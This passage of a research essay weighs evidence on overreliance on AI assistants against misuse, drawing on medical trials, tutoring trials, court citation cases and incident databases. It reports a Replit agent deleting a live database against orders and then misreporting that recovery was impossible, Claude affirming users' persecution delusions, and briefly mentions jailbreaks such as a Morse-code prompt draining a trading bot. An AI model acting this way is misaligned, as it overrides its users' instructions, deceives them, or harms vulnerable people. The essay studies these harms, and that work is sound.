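Later trials had better results. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors pasted whole cases into a customised GPT-4. They scored 85 percent when they consulted it from the start, 82 percent when they consulted it after answering, and 75 percent without it. The AI alone scored 87 percent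 in the main results (90 in the abstract), not significantly more than either group that used it. The way doctors used the tool may therefore explain much of the lost benefit in the 2023 trial.

Underreliance still occurs, though. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors with an assistant that cited its sources, and accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Doctors failed to adopt the assistant's answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and it was right. They gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the assistant was wrong.

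The doctors made the wrong choice about 36 percent of the time in the first situation and 35 percent in the second. Underreliance led to more wrong answers than overreliance only because the assistant was usually right when they disagreed. A remedy that made these doctors equally suspicious of all the assistant's answers could easily have lowered their accuracy.

### Which remedies help?

The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes appears under both good and bad answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such warnings in a randomised trial and found that they failed, as reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*.

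Wording that varies with the model's confidence is more promising. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. Among answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

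The participants' own answers were no more accurate, however. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

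Explanations should make an AI answer easier to check, but they can also make it more persuasive. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Citations may have the same drawback, since readers can misjudge what a source supports. In Chanda's study, when the assistant was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more tempting anyway.

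Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. *Is That Clear?* reports that prompts to deliberate can reduce overreliance, although users like them less. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

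Deferring more to an AI isn't always bad. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did no worse overall than those who had to give their own answer first, and scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so following it usually helped. Making people answer first also takes time, so it suits decisions where errors are common or very serious.

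The 2026 trial of behavioural nudges in 72 AI-trained doctors tested whether better information about the AI's advice would help. An accuracy cue and a traffic-light signal together raised scores by 7.6 points. That is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in Qazi's earlier trial, although the two trials may not be directly comparable. The combined result doesn't show how much each nudge contributed. An overall accuracy figure can correct only a person's average trust, while a traffic light can help them tell right answers from wrong ones if its colours follow the AI's actual errors.

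Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and an indicator light turns red for eight of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones. A doctor who checked only the red answers would do 18 checks instead of 100 and could catch eight of the ten errors. The other two would be harder to catch than if there were no light, because they would be marked green.

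## How common is overreliance on today's AI assistants, and what harm does it do?

Nobody has measured how often people accept wrong answers from AI assistants in everyday life. A researcher would have to know which answers were wrong and what users did with them, and chat records seldom show either. The evidence of harm is stronger in some areas than in others. Courts have documented harm from invented citations, and one trial measured lower grades among students who had an AI tutor. For medical advice and insecure code, we have to infer harm from the bad decisions people make in experiments. The most alarming claims are that assistants drive people into delusions. The suffering in these cases is real, but its cause is disputed.

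### Over a billion users and a few percent of errors

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports. By November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users a week and handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to *OpenAI* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of an interview with an OpenAI product lead.

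Most of what people ask AI assistants for is mundane. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8 percent of use, seeking information 24.4 percent and writing 23.9 percent. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. But some of the guidance concerns serious matters. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, about a third of American adults said they had used AI for health information or advice, and 65 percent of those users said wanting a quick answer was a major reason.

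The best current models rarely get an easy question wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

A model that is right 97 percent of the time will get five attempts in a row right only 86 percent of the time if its mistakes are independent, since 0.97⁵ = 0.86. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that 14 percent of answers are wrong, and someone who asks once still faces an error rate of 2 to 4 percent. The stricter score matters more to a person who asks the same sort of question every day and has stopped checking after a few good answers.

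Neither figure is the error rate in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, which makes it unusually hard for models, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But people also ask assistants plenty of questions that are much harder than these. Tests in specialist fields have found far more errors. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a test of five chatbots on 250 health questions in which just over half the answers were correct. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found made-up or false material in 17 to 33 percent of answers from legal research tools, even though those tools look up real documents before answering. Newer versions are probably better, but it is unclear by how much.

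We would need more than an error rate to estimate the harm from overreliance. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one factual question a week and 3 percent of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give 36 million wrong answers a week. Many of those would be about trivia, and users would spot some of the rest. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) suggests who would miss the errors. In that experiment, people saw a chatbot's answer to a question and could check it before giving their own. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people did better if they had thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

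### Medical advice to the public

The best experiment on whether chatbots help ordinary people with medical problems found that they didn't. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults and gave them written scenarios about someone with symptoms. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

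When the chatbots were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as chatbot users did, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, that would mean about 47 percent of the people without a chatbot did.

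The transcripts mostly show failures other than overreliance. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more.

Users then ignored many of the good suggestions they did get. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had learned of it from the chatbot, at least 47 percent of the people whose chatbot mentioned one left it out of their answer. This is underreliance, though it's hard to blame people who couldn't tell which suggestion to keep. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were right, only slightly better than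 if they had picked from the chatbot's list at random.

Some of the chatbots' advice would have been dangerous to follow. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. Chatbots correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

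Nobody in this experiment was ill, so we can only infer real harm from it. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone working from a written scenario, or might be too frightened to think clearly. One strength of the experiment is that the chatbots made the errors themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several similar experiments that deliberately gave people wrong answers. The age of the models is a bigger problem than the lack of ill participants. OpenAI responded that it had phased out the model tested, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

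These models already did very well at naming conditions when they had all the facts, so a more knowledgeable model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, but one that asked better questions might. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested something similar with users of the Google Health app, in a study offered to 5,960 American adults. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that took people through the steps of preparing for a doctor's appointment. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared. But everyone in the study used an AI, and the survey came immediately after the conversation, so the study can't show whether AI improved anybody's appointment, let alone their health.

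*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and followed them through to seeing a doctor. These patients were less satisfied overall than the others, found communication with their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Their doctors also found them less compliant, but easier to communicate with, because they described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better.

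Whether lower compliance is harmful depends on whether the doctor or the chatbot was right. A patient who turns down a necessary operation because a chatbot made it sound risky has overrelied on the chatbot, but one who turns down an unnecessary antibiotic has benefited from it. *Directional AI Advice* attributes the direction of the changes to the defensive caution that developers train into their models. That caution could help patients at a clinic that overprescribes but harm them at one that underprescribes.

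### Invented cases in court

Court decisions are the best evidence that overreliance on AI assistants happens outside experiments, because opposing lawyers and judges have reason to check citations, and judges record what they find. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

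The number of new cases seems to be falling, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Robert's figures imply 944 cases from before 2026, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 on 29 December 2025. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since that date, which raised the earlier total by a third. If the third-quarter figure also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, and the decline from the first quarter could disappear.

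The harm in most of these cases was modest. People representing themselves usually got a warning. The penalties Charlotin lists for American lawyers in the two weeks to 6 May 2026 ranged from $1,000 to $17,200. A few cases were worse. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order after finding invented cases in the work of both a prosecutor and the judge, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In both cases, the judge or arbitrator had failed to catch the mistakes.

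Journalists have found similar cases in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. In an assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and told it to write the most "tear-jerking" statement it could. Even if every fact in the statement was correct, the officer overrelied on Copilot, because a chatbot should not write a victim's statement to a court.

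Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That seems fair for invented citations, given that American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year. But an invented case is about the easiest AI mistake to catch. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote legal briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on rulings that a court had since set aside. A judge has no reason to write about an argument that a lawyer left out, and the client may never learn that it existed. Better models could therefore reduce the number of cases in the database without reducing the number of people who lose because their lawyer didn't check the AI's work.

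Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept making even the easy mistakes despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

### Insecure code and agents' requests

Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks and were more likely to believe that their insecure code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found less cause for concern in *Lost at C*, where 58 students wrote a program in C. Those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10 percent higher than those without one.

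Both experiments used early OpenAI coding models, so they are weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is now. Users may still be overconfident with later models, since the people who supervised a programming agent in *Looks Fine to Me* also felt sure of code with hidden defects. Nobody attacked the finished programs in any of these studies. We can infer that some insecure code causes losses, but the experiments don't measure those losses.

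A coding agent typically asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93 percent of these requests.

That looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also be good judgment. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 percent of all requests. We need to know the share of harmful requests that people approve, and we can't work that out from the overall approval rate. Suppose a user refuses seven requests in 100, and the only harmful one would delete the company's files. The user may have refused that one, or may have approved it and refused seven harmless ones.

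People who use such agents a lot tend to stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than approving every action. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

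In July 2025, Fortune reported that an AI agent made by Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin hadn't approved the deletion, so if he overrelied on the agent, it was by letting it work where it could reach live data. Someone who believed the agent's claim about the data would have given up on recovering it.

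### Three tutoring trials with three results

A student can overrely on an AI even if it never makes a mistake, because copying a correct answer may not improve the student's algebra. In 2026, three randomised trials measured how AI tutors affect learning, and their results differ widely.

The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy with an added AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so it is unsurprising that their gains were small and much like those from Khan Academy without it.

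*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 30 instructors at an American university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. A drop of that size would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

This measured harm came from access to a tutor, and overreliance is only one possible explanation. The tutor might also have taught the material badly or taken up time that students would have spent on something better. An earlier experiment gives a reason to suspect overreliance. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without GPT-4, but 17 percent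 lower in a later exam that nobody could use it for. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and about as well as those without GPT-4 in the exam.

If delegation is the problem, that would help explain why a tutor could work well under a teacher's supervision in Sierra Leone and badly elsewhere. This is still a guess, because the three trials also differed in the students' ages, the tools, the countries and the length of use.

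### What 1.5 million conversations can show

The largest study of how people defer to an AI assistant in real use comes from Anthropic, the assistant's developer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, their term for situations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values.

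The first of the study's three categories, reality distortion potential, covers conversations in which the assistant confirms or invents something false, such as, in a severe case, a user's delusion about a government plot. Value judgment distortion potential covers users who hand over moral questions, for example by asking whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential covers users who hand over personal decisions or actions, such as the man who asks for the exact text of every message to his girlfriend. The first category resembles accepting a wrong output and the third resembles delegating what one should do oneself, so the study nearly measures both halves of overreliance.

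Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds had severe rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health and wellness, but less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all use.

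Small rates can still mean a lot of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, assuming its users and answers are like Claude's.

These figures measure the potential for harm. The classifiers also flagged signs that harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or later complained that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". They detected signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (about 270), but no cases of distorted value judgments.

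Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. A transcript also can't show what the person's values were or what they did afterward. But some errors could inflate the rates. Because these cases are so rare, if the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those mistakes would make up about 40 percent of the apparent cases of distorted belief. In the main check on the classifier, over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure would count a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement.

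A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the assistant. A woman who sends her sister an angry message drafted by Claude might have written a worse one herself, or shown it to a friend who talked her out of sending it. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the regret people express reflects net harm.

Users seemed to like these conversations, just as they like sycophantic answers, since those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least among those with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, but one possibility is that different users were leaving feedback.

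### Two weeks without an assistant

Randomly assigning some people to stop using assistants provides a comparison group, which transcripts lack. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day with it, mostly on work and other practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and people in the two-week group earned $80 if they abstained for the full period.

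Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). A change of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often and feeling better supported. Their mood and broader well-being didn't improve measurably, and the two groups worked similar hours. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

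In written comments, 7.7 percent of the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42 percent reported better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change.

The result is less certain than one would expect from a randomised trial. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could have affected the ratings. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent). If the one-day dropouts were mostly people with busy social lives, the rest of that group would look lonelier, which would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Adjusting for this gave similar estimates,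 but the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

One result also fits badly with the idea that assistants replace time with other people. If they did, people who spent more time with AI each day should have benefited more from giving it up, and they didn't. The benefit was greater among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may be because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

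The harm here has been measured, and it is small and mostly separate from overreliance. A man who asks ChatGPT for a stew recipe instead of phoning his mother hasn't accepted a wrong answer, and few people would say he ought to have found the recipe himself. If he misses the conversation, he has lost something that a test of the recipe's accuracy wouldn't detect. Counting this loss as overreliance would stretch the term to cover almost any downside of using AI.

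### Attachment, delusions and the dispute over cause

Some people rely on assistants for comfort, and a few have come to believe terrible or grandiose things in long conversations with them. Companies' own figures suggest both are rare as a share of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about one Claude conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

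These figures count people in difficulty, and some users would be in difficulty even if chatbots harmed nobody. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. That is over four times the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because schizophrenia is a diagnosis and OpenAI counted signs that happened to appear in a week's messages. But the comparison shows that OpenAI's figure alone is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill.

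News reports have sometimes gone further than the evidence. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, collects articles in which American doctors warn that long conversations with chatbots are associated with some cases of psychosis. The entry classifies this as harm to which chatbots have "directly led". But the association could also arise because people who are becoming psychotic sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, or because loneliness leads to both heavy use and illness.

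There is better evidence that assistants sometimes reinforce existing delusions. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude repeatedly endorsed claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users treated each reply as further proof, and the stories grew. This probably makes some people worse, but we can't tell from a transcript whether the person would have recovered sooner without Claude or found the same encouragement in an online forum.

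The randomised evidence is inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on general psychological well-being, but their participants mostly used ChatGPT for work, and 625 people are far too few to detect a change in something as rare as psychosis. An experiment that exposed vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could compare rates of illness before and after a developer made a model less sycophantic, if they had access to both usage and medical records.

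Lawyers are now arguing about what caused the harm in individual cases. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 have sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that the company denies responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. If OpenAI's account is right, his death counts at least partly as a jailbreak harm, although he intended no harm to anyone else. His parents describe something closer to overreliance, in which a boy in distress accepted what an assistant should never have told him.

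## What do incident records and loss figures show about each kind of harm?

Public records of AI harm contain about three times as many cases of deliberate misuse as of overreliance, and probably fewer jailbreaks than either. Much of the recorded misuse is fraud, often with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Making a deepfake usually doesn't require a jailbreak. The FBI publishes a figure for losses from AI-related crime, but there is no comparable figure for losses from believing a chatbot. The records mostly cover sudden events with someone to blame, so they are weak evidence about which problem does more harm in total.

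### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and editors review them and number each incident. An incident is a single event, such as one scam call or one court filing.

Editors also search for incidents themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. After seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through local news for earlier cases. Kosovo has fewer than two million people but accounts for 14 of the 25 new incidents in the roundup's political group. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

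Incidents also vary widely in size, but each counts once. In one of the 148, scammers used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. In another, the chat service Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching incidents for 2025 and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about one person each and three were safety tests, so nearly all the cases presumably came from the other three.

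### Sorting 499 incidents by hand

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with a similar repository, AIAAIC, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI (text, images, audio or video) was at fault. Two researchers read each incident, recorded its causes, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. An incident could have several causes, so the rows below overlap.

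| What contributed to the harm | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination (false claims presented as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Improper use (professional work without proper review) | 23 | 5% |
| Weakness to adversarial prompting | 19 | 4% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |

Malicious use appears ten times as often as adversarial prompting, the category that includes jailbreaks. Deepfakes explain much of the gap. In the malicious incidents, people impersonated executives to defraud companies, faked statements by politicians, and made pornography of others without their knowledge. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a fake nude, the tool was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and alter.

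The records probably miss some jailbreaks, though. Victims of a phishing email and journalists who cover it see the email but not the prompt that produced it. Some of the 198 malicious incidents may therefore have involved an unreported jailbreak. Jailbreaks are easier to spot when the prompt itself does the damage. In one incident in Atherton's roundup, someone on the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens.

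It is harder to say how much of the table is overreliance. The improper use category comes closest, but it covers only work that requires professional training or has to meet industry standards, so it includes a lawyer who files an invented case but not a man who follows bad medical advice at home. Hallucination includes false claims whether or not anyone acted on them. Undisclosed use includes students who cheated, some of whom overrelied on AI by having it do work they should have done themselves, but it also includes publishers who used AI art in place of an artist's.

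The three categories total 159 if no incident belongs to more than one. Even this generous count of overreliance is below the 198 for malicious use. The narrowest count, the 23 cases of improper use, is slightly above the 19 for adversarial prompting. On this evidence, deliberate misuse is clearly more common in the records than overreliance, but jailbreaks are not.

Li and colleagues also found that most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI system themselves. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found the reverse, and most of the harm in it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the way generative AI does harm. That explanation is reasonable for deepfakes, whose victims are rarely the people who made them. But biased reporting could also explain part of the difference, because a woman who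 finds her face in fake pornography has good reason to complain publicly, while someone who lost money on a chatbot's advice may prefer to keep quiet.

When a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, the researchers' coding rules told them to assume the worst, which could exaggerate the harm on either side. For example, a chatbot reportedly convinced a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong, though nobody knows whether it was.

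### Counts made by language models

The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. In its current figures, about half of all incidents were intentional. Malicious actors are the largest category, ahead of failures and limitations of AI systems, and the great majority of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI involved is making deepfake videos.

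In an older edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35 percent of incidents and system failures for 22 percent. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or manipulation. Among incidents from 2025 alone, the malicious share was 57 percent. Fraud may have grown that fast, or journalists and editors may have become more interested in it.

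The classifier seems adequate for counts like these, but the evidence is limited. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers and eight language models sorted the same ten incidents. On the seven broad categories, most models matched the reviewers' final decisions about as often as the reviewers had matched each other. With ten incidents, a single changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points.

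The reviewers agreed much less on how serious the harm was. Their agreement score for severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker is therefore a better guide to which kinds of incident people report than to which kind does the most damage.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched the same database for overreliance. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents and counted only those that all three labeled as overreliance, which came to 147, or 11 percent. The instructions excluded scams and deepfakes, since someone fooled by a cloned voice doesn't know they are dealing with AI. The count covers every kind of AI, including systems that long predate chatbots, so it isn't a count of incidents with AI assistants alone.

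The true share of overreliance in the database could be higher. One of the researchers sorted 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each labelled 37 of them as overreliance, but they agreed on only 26 of those. That means 11 of the 37 incidents the models accepted were wrong by the researcher's judgment, and so were 11 of the 63 they rejected. If the same rates held across the database, the number of overreliance incidents would be

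147 × (26/37) + 1,192 × (11/63) ≈ 311,

or 23 percent of the total. This may be too high. The researchers state that half of their sample came from incidents the models had accepted, which doesn't fit a figure of 37 in 100. If the models' labels changed after the researchers drew the sample, the 63 rejected incidents would include an unusual number of close calls. The researchers themselves consider the labels good enough for describing trends but not for stronger claims.

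### What the FBI counts as "AI related"

The best-known loss figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2 percent) were "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3 percent). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, which get a lot of press, accounted for just over $5 million.

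A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI, which is a loose test. A man might send his savings to a website that promises an AI trading program that never loses. His complaint will mention AI even if a person wrote the website and the program doesn't exist. Another victim may have spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot she thought was a human boyfriend. If she never learns it was a chatbot, her complaint won't mention AI.

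The first kind of mistake makes the $893 million figure too high, and the second makes it too low. Losses from all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

Judging the harm from AI requires knowing how much it added to scam losses, and even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show this. Criminals ran investment scams before chatbots, and the FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades. If scammers would have taken four-fifths of the $893 million anyway, AI was responsible for about $179 million. Nobody has measured that fraction for these complaints. The figures also don't show how many of the scammers used a jailbreak.

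Many victims never contact the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion. The federation also estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, which may be part of that total or additional to it. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's, and the federation seems to have scaled up both FBI figures by about the same factor. If so, the $6.3 billion has the same weaknesses as the FBI's $893 million and isn't separate evidence about AI.

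### Harms that leave no report

A harm reaches these records only if someone notices it, connects it with AI, and tells the police or a journalist. Fraud victims usually notice because their money is gone, but people who rely too much on AI often don't notice the harm. A woman who puts off seeing a doctor because a chatbot told her a lump was harmless may learn months later that she has cancer, and never find out that an earlier visit would have changed her treatment.

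Slow harms such as deskilling are missing from incident databases because they involve no single event to record. Li and colleagues list the loss of critical thinking through overreliance among the harms that their data are unlikely to show. They add that people often hide unauthorised use of AI at school and at work. Deepfakes may be overrepresented because they are sensational and easy to understand. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticise databases that draw on news for favouring dramatic events reported in English.

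Mandatory reporting won't fill this gap soon. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and deals with catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Developers would not have to report a wrong answer about a lump under that law.

Records of misuse have gaps too. Fraud victims may be too ashamed to report, and records can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. We therefore can't assume that correcting for missing reports would favour overreliance. It would do so only if the correction were larger for overreliance than for misuse, and we can work out how much larger it would need to be.

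### What would reverse the ranking?

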